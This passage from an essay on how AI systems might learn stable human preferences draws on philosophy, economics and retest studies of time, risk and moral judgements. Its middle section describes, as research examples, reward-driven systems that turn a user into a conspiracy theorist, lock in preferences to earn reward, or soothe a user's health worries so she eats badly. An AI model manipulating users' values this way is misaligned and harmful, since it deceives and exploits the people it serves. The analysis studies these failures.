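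Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like it then. The Venice donor's desire is different, because during those fifty years the donor would have wanted Venice saved even if they later stopped caring. A learner could ask people whether they want a wish fulfilled even if they later lose it, and they might answer differently for two equally stable preferences.

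Parfit argues against the theory that people have most reason to do what best fulfils all the desires they have over their whole lives. He finds it plausible that a strong desire held for fifty years counts for more than one held for five minutes. But suppose the donor has only a few years to live. If both duration and past desires count, the old desires could outweigh everything the donor wants now or will ever want again, which would make it irrational to stop paying. Defenders of the theory could reply that people may ignore past desires, but they would then be admitting that it matters when someone has a desire. That makes it harder to insist that future desires count as much as present ones.

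They could also say that the donor has changed their mind about what is worth wanting, and so may ignore desires that rest on an ideal they now reject. Parfit accepts this except for changes that people regard as a corruption. But the same reasoning applies to future desires. He quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who now values risk and strong emotions and expects to value security and wealth in twenty years. If rejecting an ideal is enough to dismiss a past desire, this person may dismiss the future ones too. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay on AI systems that infer what people want, gives the similar example of young people not wanting the preferences they should expect to have in old age, a pattern it describes as hard to model as true preferences plus noise.

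In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper takes Parfit to hold that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, and doubts his argument for this. The Venice example is more convincing as an argument against letting duration decide the matter than as an argument against giving it any weight. The fifty years could give the donor some reason to pay even if the donor may reasonably stop.

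### Never overruling a choice

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, compare options without deciding which moment's preference is right. Under their criterion, option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any choice situation the analyst admits as evidence. A choice situation consists of the options and a frame, such as the default, an arbitrary anchor or the date of the choice.

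Suppose someone choosing a snack for Tuesday picks fruit on Monday and chocolate on Tuesday. Some would trust Monday's choice because the person was not yet tempted, while others would trust Tuesday's because they believe people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly in advance. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle this, so they leave fruit and chocolate unranked. They allow an analyst to disregard choices made in some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, but want the analyst to state the reasons openly.

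They prove that their ranking never runs in a circle, so following it can't lead anyone into a losing cycle of trades like the one Lichtenstein showed the student with the two bets. If a person would choose an option from a set in some admissible situation, their criterion never counts that option as worse than anything else in the set. They also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule such a choice.

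However, the criterion often gives no answer. Suppose a person has a mild present bias, with b at 0.95, and two treats are both due in 30 days. If the analyst admits every possible way of deciding, Bernheim and Rangel's formula implies that one treat counts as better only if it is worth at least 1/0.95²⁹, or about 4.4, times as much as the other. The threshold is this high because some of the admitted situations offer a small immediate treat every day that is just good enough to tempt the person to stop waiting. Someone who foresees this expects to gain very little by holding out for the better treat, and may commit today to the worse one. If the treats were a year away, the better one would have to be worth over 100 million times as much. Bernheim and Rangel accept that, with short periods such as days, their criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement,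 unless the analyst excludes some situations.

### One career, four answers

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise between a person's preferences at different times. One of his examples is Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has now lost all interest in that and is committed to studying particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place.

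Pettigrew considers whether she should follow her current values, her future values or the values she has held for longest. He prefers to combine them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later summary, he describes a person as a collective of selves with different values. With three selves, the value of option x to the whole person is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x)

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the values of x to the selves at each date, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Pettigrew's project summary for the University of Bristol compares this with combining the judgements of many climate scientists about future sea levels.

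Suppose that Blandine considers four careers at the ages of 18, 22 and 26, and will start one of them at 27. The values are invented:

| Career | Age 18 | Age 22 | Age 26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Acoustics | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Physics | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Accountancy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Four ways of combining her preferences give four different answers:

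- **Majority over time:** the band, which beats each of the other careers at two of the three ages.
- **Latest preference:** physics.
- **Bernheim and Rangel:** acoustics is better than accountancy, and every other pair is unranked.
- **Average with equal weights:** acoustics, although it is never her first choice.

The majority choice depends on the period over which Blandine is asked. If she gave the same answers at 30 and 34 as at 26, physics would beat the band by three dates to two. Averaging requires choosing weights, which can also change the result. If the two younger selves split equally the weight not given to the 26-year-old, the band wins when the 26-year-old's weight is below 0.2, acoustics wins between 0.2 and 0.8, and physics wins above 0.8. The average also assumes that a 10 at 18 means the same as a 10 at 26. If she cared ten times as much about everything at 26, physics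 would win even with equal weights. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible, and the second part of the book to setting the weights.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion amounts to a very strict stability rule, because acoustics over accountancy is the only ranking that never reverses. But, as with the safe and bold bets, what counts as stable depends on how the learner asks. A learner that asked Blandine to choose would find that she chose the band most often. If it asked her to rate each career instead, her ratings of the band and physics would change completely, while those of acoustics and accountancy would stay the same.

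In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider Pettigrew's proposal a significant step forward but raise two problems. If people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans. Averaging could also double-count a person's concern for what their later selves will want, since their present values may already reflect it.

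### When a system can change the person

It becomes more dangerous to choose the wrong weights if the system that applies them can also change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues study this with an extension of the standard model in reinforcement learning. In the standard model, a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects the person's evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good according to one cognitive state and bad according to another. The system's action affects both what happens next and how the person will judge it, with probabilities

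T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The designer has to decide which cognitive state's evaluation to use at each step. This decision doesn't matter if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

In their main example, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Bob now values each step without such material at 10 and each step with it at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would value a step without it at −100 and a step with it at 100. Suppose the system runs for ten steps and adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them. Leaving him alone earns 100, while converting him earns 800 (−100 at the first step and 900 over the other nine), so the system converts him. If only Bob's final evaluation counts,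 converting him earns 1,000. If only his initial evaluation counts, the system leaves him alone. But under that same rule, if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way and converts him back if he ever changes his mind.

Serving a fixed preference can also destroy it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his present ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is.

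Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and all of them fail in at least one such example:

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob, even with only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is |
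| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how the person changes | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, which later disillusions the user |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen cognitive state | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still make Derek a poet |
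| ParetoUD | Those of all cognitive states the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles optimising final reward, because people judge each answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under privileged reward, along with the work of Evans and colleagues, who treat a person's long-run preference as the true one.

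ParetoUD is the closest to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. The person must judge a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one cognitive state without making it worse for another. Approval after the fact would be a weaker test, since people may approve of a policy only because it changed their values. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people's decisions without forcing them. According to Carroll and colleagues, he suggests asking whether people would approve both before and after the nudge.

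For Bob, only inaction passes the ParetoUD test, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her at least sometimes, but ParetoUD rules this out. No rule that uses only the numbers can both protect Bob and help Diana. Stability rules have the same problem, because Bob's preferences last exactly as long as Diana's.

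These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system has accurate information about how every possible version of the person would judge each event. Some of the objectives also need a definition of inaction, which is hard to give for a social media feed. Different researchers have compared recommender systems with a feed in date order, random recommendations or no platform at all.

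### Keeping people as they are

A system rewarded for serving stable preferences can earn that reward by finding out which preferences last or by making them last. Suppose a person left alone has a 10% chance each month of changing their mind about something. Their preference has a 28% chance of lasting a year. If the system can cut the monthly chance to 1%, perhaps by showing the person only what they already like, the preference has an 89% chance of lasting. If the system is rewarded only for serving preferences that last a year, this would more than triple its expected reward without serving the person any better.

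Carroll and colleagues call this kind of result reward lock-in, and describe how it could arise in a cooking video game. The player at first prefers delivering finished soups to putting onions in pots, but comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A robot partner that serves the player's initial preference has an incentive to stop the player from ever adding an onion, even when adding one would raise the score, because the player might begin to like it.

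Retraining the system regularly may not help. Once people are locked in to a preference, they may ask for more of the same, and a retest will get the same answer again. The preference may still not be robust, because they might have dropped it if they had seen the alternatives. People in hardship can similarly stop wanting what they can't have. If a system makes all preferences last, repeated answers are also poor evidence of which ones are robust.

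Using stability as evidence doesn't have to create this incentive. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests that an AI could infer preferences from data it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. It would then gain nothing by changing the person in order to change the data. But the data go out of date. If the system never updates them, it holds people to their old values, and if it does, it learns partly from its own influence. Developers could check for this influence by withholding the system from a randomly chosen group. If the system's users changed their minds much less often than that group, the system might be holding their preferences in place.

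People sometimes want a system to hold them to an earlier preference. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that refuses is holding her to her earlier preference, as she asked. An assistant that aims for her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. Both could leave Alice with a stable preference, so stability alone doesn't show which assistant treated her better.

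### Persistence as a public rule

Defenders of stability can reply that a system that acts for someone over many years has to favour some of their preferences over others, and that doing nothing also favours some of them. In Blandine's case, an adviser who refused to rank the band against physics would in practice leave the decision to her latest preference. Carroll and colleagues also accept that designers must either be very cautious and risk favouring inaction, or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

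If someone has to choose the weights, persistence has the advantage that the user or an auditor can check the record of how long a preference has lasted. A company that gave more weight to a user's "wiser" or "more authentic" moments could pick whichever moments were good for business, and the user would find it hard to prove that it had. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a similar concern in the law on trustees and company directors, who may give unequal weight to the interests of different beneficiaries, but not out of self-interest or favouritism. A published rule based on duration would make favouritism easier to detect.

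This is a good argument for persistence as a fair procedure, but it doesn't show that lasting preferences matter more. The procedure's fairness also depends on how preferences are recorded. Whoever runs the system decides when to ask, how to word the questions and which options to show, and two more rounds of questions were enough to reverse Blandine's majority. The rule would therefore have to fix these choices in advance.

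It would also need to let people disown an old preference, or it would keep the Venice donor paying for a cause they no longer believe in. But a smoker could disown the wish to quit in the same way during a craving. The system could ask people to confirm the change after a week, which would filter out most cravings, but someone would still have to decide how long the wait should be.

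## How often people give the same answer twice

A system that relies on stable preferences has to decide how long to wait before asking again and how many changed answers to tolerate. Both decisions depend on how often people ordinarily give the same answer twice. Researchers have measured this for moral judgements and for choices about money, risk and sharing, and their results range from almost no consistency to a great deal.

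### The same payments a month later

Halevy ran the experiment on dated payments in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, because students would be there anyway to collect a delayed payment. Each student made 12 choices between $100 now and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. The amount at which a student switched to waiting measured their impatience. On a second list, completed the same day, the $100 would come in four weeks and the other amounts in five. Four weeks later, the students chose again between $100 now and the other amounts in a week. These payments fell on the same dates as those on the second list, but the students couldn't look at their earlier answers. Any choice could be for real money, because the ones that counted were picked at random.

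Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 48% switched at exactly the same amount when they considered the same payments again, and 60% switched within $1 of it. About three quarters of these time-consistent students were also stationary, meaning their answers about near and distant payments had matched on the first day.

The other 61 students were time inconsistent, and 25 of them (41%) had been stationary on the first day. Ignoring differences of $1 raises this share to about half. Present bias can't easily explain these students' reversals, because it should have made them more patient about distant payments than about immediate ones from the start. Only three of the 117 students fitted the textbook pattern exactly, with the same impatience about immediate payments on both days and more patience about distant ones. By a looser test, 37 of the 61 fitted it because they became less patient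 once the payments were due, but that is not significantly more than the half one would expect if people changed in random directions.

Students in the main experiment didn't know which of their two answers would count, so they may have matched them to reduce their risk. In a second experiment with 59 students, only the later choice counted, and the students didn't know in advance what they would be asked. A similar share, 42%, were exactly consistent.

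Some students may have been short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time on at least one of the two days, even when they could have had $110 a week later. Only four of them gave the same answers on the other day. A lasting preference for immediate money should have affected their answers on both days.

Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, had better evidence about cash, because they interviewed farming households in rural Nigeria about their finances every week. They asked 240 adults to divide ten vouchers between an earlier date and a date one month later. The vouchers were worth more on the later date in most versions, and all ten were worth up to about three days' wages. Each person made three allocations:

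- In April, between the next day and a month later.
- Also in April, between two months and three months ahead.
- In June, between the next day and a month later, which were the same dates as in the second allocation.

About 44% of people changed their allocation for the same dates, and 43% had treated near and distant dates differently in April. Only 24% did both, and only 10% did both in the direction that present bias predicts. In changing their allocation, 37% of people moved at least two vouchers.

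Among people who had trouble borrowing and had lost over 80% of their wealth between the two rounds, 47% had been stationary in April but later became less patient about the same dates, compared with 18% of everyone else. The first group was small, at most a quarter of the sample, but the difference suggests that many changed answers reflected people's finances rather than a change in how much they valued the future.

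The two experiments produced similar results despite important differences. The Nigerian participants saw their April allocation before they revised it, which may have encouraged some to leave it unchanged. Their earliest payment came the next day, so the experiment could also have missed a temptation that arises only when money is available immediately.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely. They differed mainly by whether the reward was money or something else, although this mattered less after correcting for the studies' modest tendency to over-report present bias. In the studies with money, the estimates also depended on how soon the "current" payment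 arrived.

An average doesn't show how many people have present bias. If b is the weight a person gives to everything later than the present, an average b of 0.9 could mean that everyone is slightly biased, or that a quarter of people have a b of 0.6 and the rest have no bias. A fixed b can explain why people break plans, but not why they give different answers to "$100 now or $105 in a week?" in different months.

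### Steady averages and changing individuals

A group's average can stay almost the same while most of its members change their answers. In Halevy's main experiment, the average amount at which students agreed to wait was $104.21 when they decided in advance and $104.92 when the payments were due. The difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the students had changed their answer, but 37 became less patient and 24 more patient, so their changes largely cancelled out. If 117 people each move their answer by $4 in a random direction, the average typically moves by about $4/√117, or 37 cents.

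A reward model trained on the pooled judgements of many people can give steady results even if each person often changes their mind, because their errors can cancel out. An assistant that learns from only one person has no one else's answers to offset that person's errors. A company whose average rating is the same as last month's therefore can't conclude that each person's answers are stable.

Two rounds of answers can have a correlation of 1 even if nobody gives the same answer twice. Suppose a bad harvest makes every household in a village demand 50 naira more in return for waiting. The most impatient households are still the most impatient, and a correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another.

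### Risk, trust and moral dilemmas

The largest collection of retests concerns risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures of attitudes to risk, using data from 579,114 people. For some measures, people said how willing they were to take risks. For others, they reported how often they did risky things such as smoking or drinking, or made choices in lotteries or simulated games. The researchers fitted a model that separates random error from real change over the years, and estimated a reliability of 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for reported frequency and only 0.25 for lotteries and games.

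Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, reviewed earlier experiments and added their own from rural Paraguay. In the review, correlations between people's answers in different rounds varied widely, with no clear difference between short and long intervals. The true correlations may be lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish.

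In Paraguay, 49 people chose between imaginary lotteries in 2007 and again in 2009, and their choices in the two years had a correlation of −0.06. Many people may not have understood the lotteries. In 2009, 27% said they would rather have 50,000 guaranis for certain than an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, although the second option could never pay less. Excluding such people didn't noticeably raise the correlation, but it left only 32. Answers about trust were more stable, especially about trust in close neighbours rather than people in general.

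Answers can be much more consistent with other participants and tasks. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (Wölbert and Riedl, 2013) reports high reliability for two choice tasks. The study retested 53 Dutch students after 5 to 10 weeks, and Chuang and Schechter list its correlations as 0.61 to 0.68 for time preferences and 0.36 to 0.68 for risk preferences.

Moral judgements might be steadier than choices between lotteries. Many psychologists, including Shalom Schwartz, who studies basic personal values, think that such values anchor people's judgements across situations. If so, people should at least judge the same situation the same way twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this with six dilemmas about killing one person to save others, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car. They asked 288 people, most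 of them British, whether the character should do it, on a scale from 1 to 7. They asked again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

Between 8% and 20% of people switched sides on each dilemma, 14% on average. About another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. Across the six dilemmas, 54% of people switched sides on at least one.

| What people answered twice | Source | Sample | Interval | Statistic | Result |
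|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or another amount in a week | Halevy | 117 students | 4 weeks | Same switching point | 45% (57% within $1) |
| Vouchers for the same two dates | Janssens and colleagues | 240 Nigerian adults | 2 months | Same allocation | 56% (63% within one voucher) |
| Time-preference tasks | Chuang and Schechter (review) | Four studies, comparisons of over 100 people | 1 week to 2 years | Correlation | 0.09 to 0.68 |
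| Giving to a shared fund | Chuang and Schechter (review) | 196 Vietnamese people | 6 years | Correlation | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Trust in people in the village | Chuang and Schechter | 39 to 123 Paraguayans | 2 to 8 years | Correlation | 0.14 to 0.53 |
| Willingness to take risks | Bagaïni and colleagues | Many panels | Up to about 20 years | Estimated reliability | 0.61 |
| Frequency of risky behaviour | Bagaïni and colleagues | Many panels | Up to about 20 years | Estimated reliability | 0.60 |
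| Lotteries and simulated games | Bagaïni and colleagues | Many panels | Mostly shorter | Estimated reliability | 0.25 |
| Moral dilemmas | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 adults | 6 to 8 days | Correlation | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Moral dilemmas | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 adults | 6 to 8 days | Switched sides | 8% to 20% |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The percentages in the last column don't provide a fair ranking of these domains because they depend on how many answers people can choose from. Halevy's list has 13 possible switching points, counting a refusal to wait for any amount, so a student could change slightly without reversing any strong preference. Similarly, about half of the answers to the moral dilemmas moved by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but most of these didn't cross the midpoint.

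Many people can also repeat their answers even when the correlation between first and second answers is zero. For example, if everyone has a 90% chance of saying no each time, regardless of their earlier answer, about 82% will give the same answer twice.

Something like this may have happened with one of the moral dilemmas, in which a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. Fewer people switched sides on it than on any other dilemma, only 8%, but its correlation was just 0.61. A dilemma about smothering a crying baby to hide from soldiers had a higher correlation, 0.74, although 12% switched sides. The surgeon dilemma's correlation was probably lower because almost everyone thinks the surgeon should not kill the patient, which leaves few differences between people for a correlation to measure.

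Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average correlation of 0.66 and note that Helzer and colleagues found the same figure in an earlier experiment. But Helzer's team averaged each person's answers to five dilemmas and then correlated the averages, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the answers to each dilemma separately and then averaged the correlations. A person's average should be at least as steady as their single answers, so the matching figures suggest that Helzer's participants, who could only answer yes or no, were less consistent on each dilemma than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's.

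The reliabilities for risk estimate how free a measure is from random error, leaving aside real change. The correlation between answers given ten years apart would be lower, because some people's attitudes to risk change in that time. So the 0.61 for willingness to take risks and the 0.66 for moral dilemmas aren't directly comparable, and they don't show that moral judgements are more stable.

### One choice or many questions

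Single answers are less reliable than averages of many. By the formula for averaging similar questions, a measure with a reliability of 0.25 would have to be given seven times for the average to reach 0.7, while one with a reliability of 0.61 would have to be given twice. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than measures with one.

The number of questions can't explain why people's choices in lotteries are so inconsistent over time, because most of the lotteries and games already combined many choices, while most of the questions about willingness to take risks were single items. One explanation is that tiredness or a misunderstood instruction can affect every choice a person makes that day, so averaging those choices doesn't remove the effect.

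Suppose that people's lasting attitudes have a variance of 1, passing states add a variance of 1 each day, and each choice adds an error with a variance of 4. One choice then has a reliability of 1/6, or 0.17. Asking twenty questions in one sitting reduces the error variance to 4/20 = 0.2 but leaves the daily variance at 1, so the reliability is 1/2.2, or 0.45. Spreading the questions over twenty days also reduces the daily variance to 1/20 = 0.05, and the reliability rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8. One question a day is therefore better than a long questionnaire for learning someone's lasting preferences.

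People who describe themselves may already do some of this averaging by drawing on memories of many occasions. But they may also be repeating a fixed idea of themselves. Chuang and Schechter suggest that stable answers about trust could reflect a well-developed self-identity or a social norm about how to answer. Such answers would be stable even if they were a poor guide to what the person wants in a particular situation.

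The Moral Foundations Questionnaire also combines answers, using people's agreement with general statements to measure how much they care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite one study in which the retest correlations for these five concerns ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, and another in which they ranged from 0.46 to 0.75. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that judgements about the questionnaire's individual items were about as stable as judgements about dilemmas. When people answer one question at a time, their general principles may therefore be no steadier than their judgements about particular cases.

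Classifying someone from a single answer is risky. Some researchers have used one dilemma to decide whether a person is a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their overall consequences, but about one person in seven would have been classified differently a week later.

### Why one threshold won't do

Psychologists often treat a retest correlation of 0.70 as adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this is only a convention. Applying it across domains would exclude lotteries and most statements about willingness to take risks, but accept reports of how much people smoke. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate the reliability of those reports at 0.91, the highest for any type of risk they examined, but note that the reports reflect addiction and opportunity as well as an appetite for risk. Many smokers want to quit, so a learner that relied on whatever passed the threshold would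 be most confident about a preference that many people don't endorse.

The choice of measure would also affect what the learner concluded about a person. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between different measures of risk preference, and of about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so more reliable measures may still disagree. Someone may consistently describe themselves as cautious and consistently choose risky bets, like the student who always preferred one bet and always put a higher price on the other.

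A more useful approach is to compare each repeated answer with how often people repeat that kind of answer anyway. By Bayes' rule, a repeat can multiply the probability that a preference is robust by at most

1 / (share of people who repeat)

In the surgeon case, 92% of people did not switch sides, so learning that someone did not switch can raise this probability by a factor of at most 1.09. Only 45% of students switched at the same amount on the payment list both times, so an exact repeat there could raise it by a factor of at most 2.2. Habit or memory would make the actual increases smaller.

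How confident a system should be before acting on a preference depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A system that chooses the tone of a chatbot's replies could reasonably act on a preference that has a 70% chance of being robust. A system that helps decide who receives a kidney should need much stronger evidence, even if people's answers about kidneys and chatbots were equally stable.

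## Whether a changed mind can be told from noise

How often people change an answer doesn't show why they change it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) give the example of a doctor who one day wants medical resources shared equally between hospitals and the next day wants them used to treat as many patients as possible. A system should learn the new view if the doctor has thought again, but ignore it if the doctor was only distracted. Two studies about who should receive a donated kidney collected enough repeated answers to test whether researchers can tell these cases apart.

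### The same two patients, twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, including six that came up in every session, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. After excluding those who answered fewer than half of the questions, the researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so a person could see it up to 20 times. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their details to make the pairs harder to recognise.

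A person's stability on a pair of patients is the share of times they picked their more frequent choice. Someone who picks the same patient 16 times out of 20 is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who decided by coin toss all 20 times would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often.

In the second study, nearly everyone agreed on three of the pairs, and average stability on these was above 99%. On the three controversial pairs, it was 86% to 88%. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while the second would gain 20 years and had one dependant but had waited two years longer. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

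These scores make people look more consistent than a single retest would. Given how much stability varied between people, two answers by the same person to a controversial pair would differ about 18% to 21% of the time, somewhat more often than people switched sides on moral dilemmas after a week.

Slips of the finger explain little of this, because people had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because on the controversial pairs people took longer when they went against their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds) than when they followed it (6 seconds). The number of features to compare doesn't fully explain it, since one of the uncontroversial pairs also differed in all five.

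The best predictor of stability was how close the two patients were in the person's own judgement. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, stability rose with the gap between the scores (rank correlation 0.54). This fits the idea that stability partly measures strength of preference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time while still judging by the same rule.

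### How often people agree with themselves

To see whether people's rules changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models choose between every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in the second study. They also compared models of different people, and models of an imaginary participant who always followed one fixed rule. These are the average rates of agreement:

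| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The third row shows that much of the disagreement comes from fitting the models, which makes the first two rows weaker evidence that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The imaginary participant in the second study always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, and used the other features only to break ties. Although this rule never changed, models fitted to different sets of 60 answers disagreed on 11.4% of pairs, more than half of the 20.4% disagreement between models of the same real person.

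Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that people change how they decide. This doesn't follow, because the imaginary participant also never made a mistake. A real person with fixed priorities who answers some questions carelessly will make different mistakes in each session, and the models will learn from them. The imaginary rule was also unusually easy to learn, since waiting time alone determines the answer for three quarters of the possible pairs. A better control would simulate each participant with fixed weights on all the features and a realistic error rate.

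The comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, with up to 600 answers instead of 60, so those models probably fitted better. If fitting errors are independent and the models with more data are nearly exact, two people's single-session models would agree only about 68% of the time. People's agreement with themselves would then exceed their agreement with a stranger by nearly 12 points, about twice the difference in the table.

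### Stable answers and stable rules

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with a similar design. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. The patients differed in up to eight features. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pairs involved more trade-offs.

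Keswani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. Response stability is the score that Boerstler and colleagues used, the share of answers that match a person's usual choice. Model stability compares the models fitted to two of the person's sessions, and corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

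If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6.

A person can have one kind of stability without the other. Someone might waver over two closely matched patients while applying the same priorities throughout. Someone else might repeat all six answers but start deciding other cases differently. Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

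| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most features, and their importance kept changing |

"Unstable" here only means less stable than the median participant. The model stability score used for this split may also be flawed, because its formula adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions instead of averaging it. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, someone who attended three sessions would score about half as high as an equally consistent person who attended five.

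The groups differed in how well a learning system could predict their answers. With a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, although this model predicted every group worse than the individual networks did.

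A higher error rate doesn't show that the system has learned the wrong values. If a person departs from their own priorities at random in 20% of answers, a model that captures those priorities exactly will still mispredict 20% of their answers.

### Patterns that noise can produce

Keswani and colleagues argue that changed answers are more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when the choice was difficult, when they used more features and when they took longer. But random noise would also produce more changes on difficult choices, as the softmax rule predicts.

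Noise could also explain why unstable people seem to use more features. Keswani and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is 0 if a person relies on one feature and about 2.08 if they rely equally on all eight. A model fitted to 60 answers chosen by coin toss would tend to give small, arbitrary weights to all eight features, so a person who answered at random would appear to have considered all of them.

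Their evidence that the least stable group kept revising its priorities has a similar weakness. They measured change by adding up the squared changes in each feature's importance from one session to the next, a total that can never fall. If the estimated importance of waiting time goes 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, the total rises from 0.04 after the first change to 0.16 after the last, even though the final estimate equals the first. So the strong correlation they report between this total and the number of sessions (0.74) doesn't show that anyone's priorities moved in a particular direction.

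Ratings can shift in a consistent direction even when preferences have not changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* simulates people who rated items, chose between items they had rated equally, and then rated everything again. Ratings of the chosen items rose relative to those of the rejected ones, although the simulated people's true preferences stayed fixed. Two items can get equal ratings by chance even though a person prefers one of them, and both the choice and the second rating are then likely to favour the preferred item.

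A more informative test is whether disagreement grows with time. Fitting errors and a constant rate of carelessness should cause as much disagreement between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the time between sessions increased, with a correlation of −0.12. (They once call this correlation positive, but the sign and the graph both show a decline.) The relationship is weak, since elapsed time accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks.

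They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased over time in three of four tests. For models trained on the first session, the increase was less than one percentage point each time the number of later questions doubled.

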